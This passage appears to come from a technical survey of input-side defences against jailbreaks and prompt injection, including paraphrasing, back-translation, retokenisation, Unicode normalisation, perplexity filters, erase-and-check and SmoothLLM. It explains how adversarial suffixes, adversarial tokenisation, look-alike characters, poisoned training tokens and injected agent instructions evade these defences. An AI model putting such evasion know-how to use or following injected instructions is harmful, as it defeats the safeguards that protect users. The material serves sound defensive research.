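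The network also nearly eliminated the loss in performance for users of Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but Llama-2's InstructionFollow score still fell from 44.7 to 31.1. The defence also takes a lot of computation, since the system has to alter the prompt several times, answer every copy and judge every answer.

Readable attacks did better when the attacker could test prompts on the protected system. With that access, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna was 34% against the full defence and 70% against a single paraphrase, compared with 76% against no defence. Ji and colleagues did not run a suffix search against the protected system, so the 2% in the table applies only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

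### Working back from the reply

Every paraphraser reads text that the attacker wrote. Back-translation, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, starts from the model's reply instead, which the attacker can influence only indirectly. It works as follows:

1. The protected model answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal.
2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses the request behind it. If several requests are possible, it picks the most harmful.
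3. The protected model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets the standard refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original answer from the first step.

A harmful answer usually contains enough information to guess what the user asked for. The guessed request is a plain sentence without a suffix or a cover story, so the model can refuse it as usual. Users with harmless requests receive the answer to their original wording, so no detail is lost.

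The danger for them is a wrong guess that sounds harmful. To limit this, the system checks whether the guess *S*′ fits the original answer with tokens *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on. It calculates the average log-probability of the first *N* tokens,

*l* = (1/*N*) Σ log p(*o*ᵢ | *S*′, *o*₁ … *o*ᵢ₋₁),

and ignores the guess if *l* is below −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. Without this check, Vicuna's score on MT-Bench fell from 6.80 to 6.11. With it, the score was 6.34, still lower than the 6.69 with paraphrasing. On GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B, back-translation cost slightly less quality than paraphrasing.

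Wang and colleagues also used 50 harmful requests. On Vicuna-13B, suffixes succeeded in 92% of attempts without a defence, 16% with paraphrasing and 2% with back-translation. The gap between the two defences was much larger for AutoDAN, which succeeded in 96%, 70% and 4% of attempts respectively. When PAIR could test its prompts on the protected system, paraphrasing did not lower its success rate, which was 96%, compared with 44% against back-translation. These rates may be too low, because GPT-4 rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a success.

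Back-translation roughly doubled the time for a harmless prompt, from 41.6 to 86.9 seconds. The second answer is used only to check whether the model refuses, so Wang and colleagues also tried stopping it after 20 tokens. This cut the time to 49.9 seconds but raised the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 2% to 4%.

Like paraphrasing, the method relies on a model that refuses plain harmful requests, so it would do little to protect Alpaca. It can also fail if the attacker gets the model to answer in a cipher that the second model can't read. Wang and colleagues did not test it against a white-box suffix search that takes the defence into account.

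### Rewriting documents for agents

Since 2025, several papers have applied rewriting to documents instead of users' prompts. They focus on agents, which are language models that use tools to read email, browse the web or run programs. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) suggests paraphrasing incoming text automatically, because new wording or a different order can break up hidden commands and special token patterns.

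Paraphrasing works against attacks that need exact tokens, but most injected instructions have a plain meaning. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's messages, a faithful paraphrase will contain it too. Newer systems therefore have the rewriter leave out some of the content. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a model inspects everything a tool returns, removes instructions unrelated to the user's task and passes on the rest in its original format. The rewriter in *CausalArmor* (2026) also receives the user's request, and keeps only factual data relevant to it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, includes a rewriter that reduces a text to neutral, factual information.

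These rewriters are semantic checks, and their task is harder than ordinary paraphrasing. Recipes and installation guides consist of instructions, and an agent asked to install a program needs to follow the guide. The rewriter has to distinguish these legitimate instructions from the attacker's. It also processes the attacker's text, so an attacker can aim an injection at the rewriter as well as the agent.

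*Render Before Reading* (2026) converts all untrusted text into an image instead of paraphrasing it, then passes the image to a model that can read images. This helps because such models are less likely to follow instructions in an image than in text. The wording stays intact, which matters for code and quotations. The defence does not protect against attacks that use images, and it would stop working if developers trained their models to follow written instructions equally well in images and text.

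### Rewording training data

Developers can also paraphrase a model's training data to defend against planted tokens. An attacker adds such a token to training examples of one category so that the model learns to associate the two. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, studied text classifiers fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added parameters. It found that one planted token per text was enough to steer a model, and that paraphrasing was a partial defence.

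Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) give the full results in a longer paper, *LoRA Users Beware*. Their base model sorted 25,000 test texts into two categories of 14,003 and 10,997. They then fine-tuned it on data in which every text of the first category contained a date. When they added such a date to every test text, the model put 24,686 of them in the first category. In another experiment, a planted token could manipulate 50.1% of predictions, and paraphrasing the training data reduced this to 18.8%.

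Some of the remaining 18.8% may be ordinary classifier error. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), an honours thesis that extends this work, reports manipulation rates of about 19% for planted markup and 18% for country names when Qwen2-7B did the paraphrasing. Qwen2 kept 3% of the markup and 21% of the country names, so if surviving tokens caused the manipulation, the rate should be higher for country names. The same classifier, DistilBERT, got 20 to 24% of film reviews wrong with nothing planted in them.

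Paraphrasing fails more clearly when the planted token could belong in the text. In one of the thesis's examples, the word "Aquamarine" followed a negative review, and the paraphraser took it for the film's title and worked it into the new sentence. Three paraphrasers kept the name "Shakespeare" in 45% to 82% of texts, depending on the model and the data. In eight combinations that the researchers selected because over 75% of the planted tokens survived, adding the token of the opposite category changed 62% to 85% of the classifier's predictions. These figures therefore describe a bad case, but an attacker can choose tokens in the same way.

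In Mateos Salles's experiments, paraphrasing the training data lowered accuracy for two models but not for a third, although he concludes that it does not harm performance. DistilBERT classified 79.7% of the original film reviews correctly after training on originals, but 76.1% after training on paraphrases. DialoGPT-medium's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 59.4%, and recovered only when the test reviews were paraphrased too. Automatic grammar correction was no substitute for paraphrasing because it left 70 to 95% of the planted names and numbers in place.

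## Retokenising and normalising the input

Retokenisation should affect ordinary users less than paraphrasing does, because it leaves their wording alone. Normalisation replaces disguised characters with standard ones and deletes invisible ones. Neither step needs a second language model, and both take almost no time.

### BPE-dropout, worked through one word

The usual method of retokenisation comes from machine translation. In *BPE-Dropout*, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) wanted to train translation models on several splits of each word, so that the models would learn how its parts fit together. Ordinary BPE always splits a word the same way, because at each step it applies the highest-ranked available merge in its table.

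BPE-dropout randomises the merges. At each step, it drops each available merge with probability *p* and applies the highest-priority merge that remains. A merge dropped at one step can return at the next. The process stops when no merges are available or all of the available ones have been dropped in that step.

A merge table might consist of "l" + "o", "lo" + "w" and "e" + "r", in that order. At *p* = 0, no merges are dropped, so the five letters of "lower" become "lo" + "w" + "e" + "r", then "low" + "e" + "r", and then "low" + "er", the canonical split.

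At *p* = 0.4, the program starts with two available merges, "l" + "o" and "e" + "r". Suppose it strikes out the first and keeps the second. The word is now "l" + "o" + "w" + "er", and the only available merge is "l" + "o". If the program strikes that out again, it stops, and the model receives four tokens instead of two. Adding up all possible runs gives these probabilities:

| Result at *p* = 0.4 | Tokens | Probability |
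|---|---|---|
| low + er | 2 | 38.9% |
| low + e + r | 3 | 14.4% |
| lo + w + er | 3 | 11.5% |
| lo + w + e + r | 4 | 9.6% |
| l + o + w + er | 4 | 9.6% |
| l + o + w + e + r | 5 | 16.0% |

The average is 3.1 tokens. At *p* = 1, the result is always single characters.

With a real vocabulary, a defender can set the BPE-dropout rate, *p*, but can't know how many extra splits a given input will get. Steger and colleagues ran BPE-dropout 50,000 times on a 15-word sentence, using the Llama 3 tokeniser. The average number of splits was 0.75 at *p* = 0.1, 22 at *p* = 0.5 and 53 at *p* = 0.75. Individual runs at *p* = 0.5 ranged from 6 splits to 44.

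Every split also makes the input longer. Provilkov and colleagues' translation data grew to about 1.25 times its normal length at *p* = 0.1, and a defence needs a higher rate. Longer inputs take more computation and fill more of the model's context window.

### The test of 2023

BPE-dropout can disrupt an adversarial suffix because the attacker's search tuned the suffix's exact tokens. If the search chose "low" and the model receives "lo" + "w", the model never uses the embedding that the search relied on. Dropout also splits the request, but Zheng and colleagues later found that models usually understand oddly split text. The defence is meant to break the suffix while keeping the request understandable.

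Jain and colleagues tried dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.8 and averaged four runs, because the splits are random. A rate of 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. These were the attack success rates at that rate:

| Model | Suffix, no dropout | Suffix, dropout 0.4 | Plain request, no dropout | Plain request, dropout 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
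| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

About half of the attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco still succeeded after retokenisation, whereas paraphrasing had cut the rates to 5% on Vicuna and 33% on Guanaco. On Vicuna, a request with a broken-up suffix was almost five times as likely to succeed as one with no suffix, so a suffix evidently doesn't need all its tokens intact to work.

The rise on Falcon is weak evidence about retokenisation. Falcon complied with more plain requests (78%) than requests with a suffix (70%), so the suffix wasn't helping the attacker in the first place.

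Retokenisation did not clearly reduce performance on ordinary prompts less than paraphrasing did. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.41 to 47.64, a loss of 12%, and Guanaco's fell from 53.23 to 48.94, a loss of 8%. With paraphrasing, the losses were about 10% and 15%. On Vicuna, the supposedly milder defence therefore stopped far fewer attacks and lowered the win rate slightly more.

A higher dropout rate breaks up more of the suffix but also makes the request harder to read. In one example from Jain and colleagues, Vicuna complied without dropout and refused at a dropout rate of 0.4. At 0.8 it apologised and asked the user to clarify the question. Their search for stock refusal phrases would have counted this confused reply as a refusal.

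They also tried a suffix of single characters separated by spaces, which BPE-dropout cannot split. This attack was weak on Vicuna, succeeding in 7% of attempts without dropout and 11% with it. On Guanaco it succeeded in 77% of attempts without dropout and 50% with it, so with dropout it did no better than the original suffix. However, they did not account for the random splitting of the request when searching for this suffix, and a more thorough attacker might have done better.

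### How a defence can weaken refusal

With dropout, Vicuna complied with 11% of plain harmful requests, up from 6% without it. These requests had no suffix to disrupt, so the defence only did harm. Jain and colleagues checked that the replies were coherent, and concluded that the models had learned to refuse properly tokenised requests but were not good at refusing ones with disrupted tokenisation.

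A rise of five percentage points on one model from 2023 would be weak evidence by itself, but Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) provide more in *Adversarial Tokenization*. To test whether refusal depends on the canonical split, they randomly split a harmful request at increasing distances from the canonical split and scored the replies from 0 (refusal or useless answer) to 1 (full compliance). The canonical split tended to get the lowest scores on all three of their models. On Llama 3, the score rose as the splits became finer and then fell again, probably because the model understood the request less well.

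This makes it harder to choose a dropout rate. The splits should be fine enough to break the suffix but coarse enough to keep the request readable, and on Llama 3 refusal may be weakest in that range. The curves come from a single request, so their exact shape is not very reliable.

Splits that an attacker chooses do more damage than random ones. When Geh and colleagues searched for effective splits of the AdvBench requests, the average score rose from 0.02 to 0.28 on Llama 3 and 0.15 on Gemma 2, and from a similar level to 0.21 on OLMo 2. BPE-dropout splits are random, but the defender draws a new one each time someone sends the request. If each draw independently had a 5% chance of letting the request through, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%. The defender could always give the same text the same random split, but an attacker could then get a new draw by changing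 a comma.

Other input-side defences can also backfire. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences against attacks in ordinary language, found that attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it in 11 of 30 single-turn combinations of model and defence. Some of these models refused every attack when undefended, so the defences caused all the successful attacks on them, though the success rate was at most 11%.

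### Training on random splits

Jain and colleagues suggested applying BPE-dropout during fine-tuning as a remedy, so that the model learns to refuse harmful requests however they are split into tokens. Steger and colleagues tested the wider idea in April 2026 on tasks unrelated to refusal, comparing three ways of drawing random splits.

StochasTok, which Sims and colleagues published in 2026, starts from the canonical tokenisation and repeatedly replaces a random token with two tokens that spell the same text. The setting *α* determines the number of splits as a share of the original number of tokens, so *α* = 0.5 means one split for every two tokens. Because the method only cuts tokens in two, it can't produce every possible tokenisation. If the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok can't turn the token "revolution" into "re" + "vol" +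 "ution", because either first cut would need a missing token. It is also more likely to produce some tokenisations than others.

StochasTok-Uni first sets the number of cuts for each token, then samples uniformly from all ways of making them. It can therefore split "revolution" into "re" + "vol" + "ution". Uniform-K fixes the number of splits for the whole text and samples uniformly from all token sequences at that distance from the canonical one. Its pieces may cross the boundaries of the original tokens.

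The main test was Language Game, a set of questions such as which of four words contains the most "b"s. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1b on it with different kinds of splits and then tested it on canonical text and on text split completely at random:

| Splits in training | *α* | Accuracy, canonical text | Change on randomly split text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
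| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| StochasTok | 1 | 95.0% | −0.3 points |
| StochasTok-Uni | 1 | 95.0% | +1.4 points |
| Uniform-K | 1 | 94.8% | +2.8 points |

With enough random splits in training, the loss disappears and accuracy on ordinary text doesn't fall. The small gains at the bottom are probably specific to the task, because smaller pieces make it easier to see the letters the questions ask about.

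An attack that searches for the worst split is a harder test. It cut the canonically trained model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, but the model trained with Uniform-K still reached 69.6%. In further experiments with wider searches, training on more of the possible splits helped, while choosing more evenly among the same splits made no significant difference. Training with BPE-dropout also worked better than canonical training alone.

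Random splits gave less protection during pretraining than during fine-tuning, and they made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Steger and colleagues pretrained a very small model, with 50 million parameters, on ordinary and on split text. Pretraining with *α* = 0.5 reduced its perplexity on split text from 475 to 30 but raised it on ordinary text from 30 to 53. A model that learns to predict split text has to spread its predictions over many ways of splitting the same word. Fine-tuning avoids this because the developer can split the question and keep the answer in its canonical tokenisation.

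The third approach puts solved examples in the prompt, with the example questions split into tokens at random, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Llama-8b scored 70.3% on randomly split Language Game questions after ten canonically tokenised examples, and 81.8% after ten examples split with StochasTok. On six general benchmarks, the gains were mostly a few points or less. Against a search for the worst split, five such examples raised accuracy from 18.8% to 50.4%, a large gain without training.

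Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a change of tokens can move a model's output. For a simplified model with one layer and an attacker who changes at most *k* tokens, the limit is

γ = √2 · ‖*W*‖ · (*d* / (*d* − 1))² · *C*₁ · *C*₂ · √*k*,

where ‖*W*‖ measures the size of the embedding table, *d* is the number of values in each embedding, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the weights of the later parts of the model. Changing one token swaps one row of the table for another. With *k* swaps, the embeddings shift by at most √2 · ‖*W*‖ · √*k*, and the rest of the model can magnify this shift only by a fixed factor. Four times as many changes therefore only double the limit.

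The formula applies to any model of this kind, regardless of its training, so it doesn't prove that random splits help. They would help if they made the model less sensitive, and there is some evidence that they do. After training on random splits, Llama-1b's activations for different splits of the same word were closer together, especially in the deeper layers. The proof also treats each change as a replacement, but a split adds a token and shifts all the later ones.

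All these tasks are question answering, so none of the results measures refusal. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, tested the remedy on refusal with five families of open models. They first searched 30,000 examples from three public collections of safety-training data and found no prompts with deliberately broken-up words. They then fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests with altered characters. Supervised fine-tuning stopped the attacks on three of the five families, but only by making the models refuse more harmless prompts. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies did not reliably fix the problem. The models had apparently learned to treat odd-looking text as a reason to refuse, whether or not the request was harmful. Li and colleagues trained only a small number of added parameters, so training more of the model might work better.

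Guard classifiers have the same problem. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a Russian-language guard model trained on disguised text. The model wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests in clean text but 13.9% of disguised ones. Over successive rounds of training, reducing one type of error repeatedly increased the other.

### Restoring the canonical split

An attacker can use a damaging split only if the model receives those exact tokens. A service can prevent this by accepting only text and tokenising it itself, or by converting any token numbers it receives back to text and retokenising that text. The attack by Geh's group therefore mainly threatens models that people run themselves and services that accept token numbers without retokenising.

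For a text-only service, training on random splits adds protection mainly against altered spellings, which re-encoding does not change. Applying BPE-dropout after re-encoding counteracts the re-encoding, because the model again receives a non-canonical split, although a random one instead of one chosen by the attacker.

Reserved control tokens mark, for example, where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, so an attacker who spells one out in plain text can make their text look like something other than user input. In *Nameless Tokenization* (2026), 27.3% of 16,415 altered spellings put a reserved token into the model's input when there was no defence. A tokeniser flag reduced this to 5.1% on average, but only to 18.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. Filters that looked for the spellings blocked all of them, but also blocked legitimate content, such as a programmer's question about how chat formats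 work.

### Normalising characters

Re-encoding also leaves lookalike and invisible characters in place. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical, but they have different numbers in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and the tokeniser gives them different tokens. An invisible character in the middle of a word also changes how the tokeniser splits it.

Unicode normalisation removes some of this variety. *Data interference* (2025) explains the two kinds of equivalence behind it. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, such as "é" as one character and as "e" plus a separate accent. (This has nothing to do with canonical tokenisation.) Compatibility-equivalent characters share an abstract meaning but differ in appearance, such as an ordinary "A" and the wide "A" of East Asian typesetting. The normalisation form NFC unifies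 only the first kind, and NFKC unifies both:

| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" plus separate accent | "é" | "é" |
| Wide "A" | Unchanged | "A" |
| Gothic-style "T" | Unchanged | "T" |
| Cyrillic twin of "a" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zero-width space (invisible) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Attackers most readily use the tricks in the last two rows, which need separate steps: a table that maps look-alikes to Latin letters, and a list of invisible characters to delete. Researchers have measured the effect of these steps mainly on detectors of AI-written text, which are vulnerable to the same tricks. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), swapping in look-alikes fooled a detector in 41% of cases. NFKC left that figure unchanged, but a look-alike table reduced it to 2%.

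*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that cleaning restored 97% of documents with invisible characters byte for byte. One detector had wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written texts containing such characters, and after cleaning it flagged 1%. For look-alike characters, Unicode's full list worked worse than a short, hand-picked table. The full list reversed 98% of the substitutions, compared with 62% for the short table. But it failed to restore detection, and it increased false flags on unaltered human-written text for four of nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none.

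Fewer results exist for safety classifiers, but they are similar. *Baszta* (2026) tested a Polish classifier on 520 prompts with six kinds of disguise, which changed 8.7% of its verdicts. A cleaning step that replaced look-alike characters with Latin letters, repaired spacing and reversed digit-for-letter swaps cut this to 3.0%, and to zero for look-alikes. The developers generated the disguises themselves, and they concede that the test does not measure how the classifier would perform against an attacker who adapts to the cleaning.

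Cleaning reverses only the changes its designer foresaw. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied NFKC, uniform lower case and tidied spacing to prompts with random character noise. Each request came in 100 distinct versions, and all 100 were still distinct after cleaning. The attacks succeeded about as often as before, because the step could undo random capitals but not scrambled or altered letters. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) measured how well preprocessing carries over to new attacks on models that choose between options. In one set of tests, the step that worked best on the injected instructions used in its development cut their success rate from 22.9% to 6.5%, but it cut the rate for a new kind of disguised injection only from 15.5% to 11.3%.

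Developers also have to decide when to clean the text. The detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) trains on raw text, and the system cleans only the text it has to classify. An earlier version also cleaned the training data, which removed disguises that the detector could have learned from.

Many of these characters have legitimate uses, so normalising them can corrupt ordinary users' text. NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25. Some cleaning steps, including the one in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, delete accents, which turns the Polish word *kąt* ("angle") into *kat* ("executioner"). A table that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones is safe for Polish, but in Russian it would replace some letters and leave others, creating the same mixed-script words it is supposed to repair.

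Invisible characters matter most in Persian. The zero-width non-joiner keeps two letters from connecting, as in the standard spelling of *mi-ravam*, "I go", an example given in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). According to *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025), writers also use it with plural endings and in compound nouns, though informal texts often omit it or replace it with a space. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) describes a collection of texts in Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan, in which 38% of the responses contained the character. A filter that deletes every invisible formatting character would alter all of those responses.

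The same collection also shows why Persian needs some normalisation. Arabic and Persian have separate codes for letters that look alike, and the text mixed them. As a result, the keyword search failed without warning and found no mention of school closures, although 442 accounts described them.

The better filters are therefore narrow. *Institutional Books* (2026), a system for cleaning scanned books, deletes the zero-width space but keeps the joiner and non-joiner because they carry meaning in Arabic, Persian and Indic scripts. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of hidden instructions in invisible characters, recommends removing one block of rarely used characters and suspicious runs of zero-width characters. Deleting whole categories of characters would also damage emoji. A defender could fold look-alike letters only in words that mix scripts, which would leave ordinary Russian text unchanged.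 Alternatively, the guard classifier could check both the original and the cleaned text while the main model receives only the original. Cleaning would then affect users only if the guard raised a false alarm, but it would not help the main model refuse attacks itself.

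## Filtering, deleting and randomly altering suspect text

Unlike paraphrasing and retokenisation, a filter passes most prompts on unchanged. Other defences delete parts of a prompt or alter random characters to expose a harmful request that an adversarial suffix would otherwise hide.

### Measuring how odd a text looks

Perplexity condenses a language model's next-token probabilities into one number, which a defender can use to score a text that somebody else wrote. For a text with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

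log perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log p(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a fluent phrase the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. This is about the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. Four tokens of gibberish might get 0.001, 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.0005, which gives a perplexity of about 1,800.

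The simplest filter calculates the perplexity of the whole prompt and flags the prompt if that figure exceeds a threshold. An attacker can get round this by adding fluent text. If 180 tokens with a perplexity of 3.2 come before 20 tokens with a perplexity of 1,800, the whole prompt's perplexity is only about 6. A windowed filter therefore splits the prompt into short chunks and flags the prompt if any chunk exceeds the threshold.

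In their 2023 tests, Jain and colleagues used ten-token windows and set each threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench, so that no plain AdvBench request would trigger the filter. The windowed filter caught every adversarial suffix, and the whole-prompt filter missed 1% on one of the five models. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6% of harmless AlpacaEval instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. These rates ranged from about 2% to 16%, depending on the model used to calculate perplexity.

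AdvBench requests are short and plain, so a threshold based on them is probably too strict for the other things people type. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that program code, web addresses and mathematics all tend to have high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) had the same problem in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They trained a small classifier on both perplexity and prompt length, which removed the false alarms and still caught most of the attacks in their test set.

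Even a modest rate of false alarms is a serious problem if the filter blocks what it flags. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that catches every attack and flags 9% of the other prompts raises about 90 false alarms for each attack it catches. Jain and colleagues considered that untenable, so they preferred paraphrasing flagged prompts to blocking them. Paraphrasing every prompt lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval score by about 10%, so paraphrasing 9% of them should lower it by about 1% on average. The actual drop may be larger, because filters tend to flag code, which rewording easily breaks.

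### When the attack reads like ordinary text

Anything that passes the filter also escapes the paraphraser behind it. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and fluent, by minimising

(1 − *a*) · (loss on the compliant opening) + *a* · (log perplexity of the suffix).

When Jain and colleagues set *a* to 0.1, the attack nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% of attempts passed the windowed one. At higher settings, attacks succeeded less often than requests without a suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised the attack success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. If success and passing the filter were independent, about 17% of the ten-token attacks would do both, compared with 5% of the 20-token attacks.

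Jain and colleagues attributed this result to the weakness of the search methods available in 2023. Newer attacks either build a suffix one token at a time, balancing fluency against effect at each step, or train a second model to write it. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) compared 1,012 prompts from five kinds of suffix attack, most of them fluent, with 1,012 harmless prompts. On Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen attack prompt had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen harmless one in only 46% of cases, which is no better than chance.

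That figure partly reflects the test's design. The harmless prompts were chosen to match the perplexities of the fluent attacks, so a whole-prompt filter was bound to fail. The result shows how filters perform when users write unusual text and attackers write smooth text, but it doesn't give the error rate in everyday traffic. The best windowed filter reached an F1 score of 0.74. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Flagging every prompt in this test would have scored 0.67, so the filter was of little use.

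Their own detector measures entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token before it sees which one comes. It compares the entropy at each user token with typical values for the developer's fixed instructions, which gives a standardised score *Z*ₜ, and keeps a running total:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ).

If the scores are 0.5, −1, 2, 1.5 and 2, the total goes from 0.5 to 0, 2, 3.5 and 5.5. One odd token has little effect because the total soon falls back, but a run of them pushes it over the alarm threshold. On the same prompts, this detector had an F1 score of 0.82. Used as a first check before Llama Guard, a much slower guard classifier, it cut calls to Llama Guard by 17 to 22% on mostly harmless traffic without making detection worse. None of the five attacks was designed to keep entropy steady, so an attacker who aimed for that might do better.

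The detector also shows roughly where the suspicious text begins. Almost 80% of its alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 17 to 46% for windowed perplexity. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* presents a method that labels individual tokens as suspicious. A defender who knows which part of a prompt is the attack can delete that part instead of blocking the whole prompt.

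### Deleting tokens and checking again

A defender who can't locate the suffix can try deleting different numbers of tokens from the end of the prompt. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, call this erase-and-check. The defender sets a maximum number of tokens to erase, *d*, and uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d*. If it labels any version harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

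Take a harmful request of 12 tokens with a suffix of three, and let *d* be 5. The filter reads versions with 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 tokens. The version with 12 is the original request, without the suffix. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the system rejects the prompt whatever the three added tokens were. In general, for every suffix of at most *d* tokens,

share of attacked prompts rejected ≥ share of plain harmful requests that the filter detects.

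This guarantee is unusually strong because it covers fluent suffixes, attacks not yet invented and attackers who know the whole system. The defender can also calculate it in advance by testing the filter on plain requests. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 AdvBench requests, and a small DistilBERT classifier trained for the purpose detected all 120 requests held out for testing.

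The guarantee covers only added tokens. If the attacker rewords the request or wraps it in a story longer than *d* tokens, the filter may not flag any version it checks. The guarantee also assumes that the suffix starts a new token. When a prompt arrives as text, the end of the request and the start of the suffix can merge into one token, so deleting tokens can't restore the exact request. The filter would probably still flag a request with a slightly damaged last word, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

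Wider guarantees quickly become unaffordable. For a prompt of 100 tokens with *d* = 20, the filter may have to read this many versions:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, one by one | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

For tokens scattered one by one, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt with at most two deletions and 28 seconds with six.

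Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of misjudging a harmless text, 21 checks would wrongly reject about 10% of harmless prompts. Deletion can also make a harmless question look harmful, as when "How do I steal the show?" becomes "How do I steal". Kumar and colleagues therefore included shortened versions of harmless prompts when training DistilBERT. With deletions at the end, DistilBERT passed 98% of harmless prompts and Llama 2 passed 97%. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, so they may be easier to judge than real ones.

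Faster versions lack this guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, and still detected over 90% of harmful requests with suffixes that had been optimised against DistilBERT. The original request would be among the checked prompts only about 30% of the time, so removing part of a suffix must usually be enough to break it. Another repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful, and detected 94% of harmful requests after nine rounds.

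### Cutting out the suffix

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) makes a single deletion instead of trying many. A segmentation model first splits the prompt into sentence-like pieces, even if it has no punctuation. A BERT classifier then labels each piece as normal text or part of a suffix. Any flagged piece between two normal ones is relabelled as normal, because a real suffix rarely appears there. The system deletes the remaining flagged pieces and passes on the rest, or raises an alarm if the developer prefers. Like paraphrasing, this defence relies on the protected model to refuse the request that is left.

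For training, they attached 419,429 known suffixes to ordinary instructions. They then tested the defence on harmful requests from two benchmarks, with 20 suffixes per request, and counted an attack as successful if any of the 20 worked:

| Protected model | Attack success, no defence | With suffix filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, stronger suffixes | 93.1% | 4.0% |
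| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, stronger suffixes | 18.4% | 3.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, the defence reduces attack success to below 4%, but the results for GPT-3.5 contradict this. Khachaturov and Mullins blame GPT-3.5's weak safety training, and describe a case where two ordinary-looking words left over from a suffix made it comply. The filter removed the whole suffix in 76.4% of cases, so leftovers were common. However, 20 tries per request is a demanding test. If the tries were independent, a success rate of 16.9% would mean fewer than 1% of individual suffixes worked.

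A bigger concern is that the attacks weren't adapted to this defence. The test suffixes came from the same family of suffix-writing models as much of the training data, which makes them easier to recognise. Khachaturov and Mullins also tried two attacks that repeat parts of the prompt to evade perplexity filters. On 50 requests to GPT-3.5, filtering reduced the attacks' success rates from 80% to 18% and from 78% to 16%. But nobody optimised a suffix to fool the BERT classifier, and the attacks on DistilBERT show that such classifiers can be fooled.

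Ordinary users see little loss of accuracy on most tasks. Accuracy on school mathematics changed by at most 1%. On WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a word in a sentence refers to, it fell by 3.9% for Mistral-7B and 5.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two added models need only 1.7 gigabytes of memory, and the protected model still runs once per prompt.

### Altering random characters and taking a vote

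Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, neither locate the suffix nor delete it. They noticed that suffixes are fragile: altering a tenth of the characters could cut the success rate from 98% on Vicuna to below 1%. This makes sense, since one changed character can split a word into quite different tokens. SmoothLLM works in four steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt.
2. Alter *q*% of the characters in each copy at random, by replacing them, inserting new ones or overwriting one continuous stretch.
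3. Have the protected model answer every copy, and judge whether each answer is harmful.
4. Take a majority vote, and return a random answer from the winning side.

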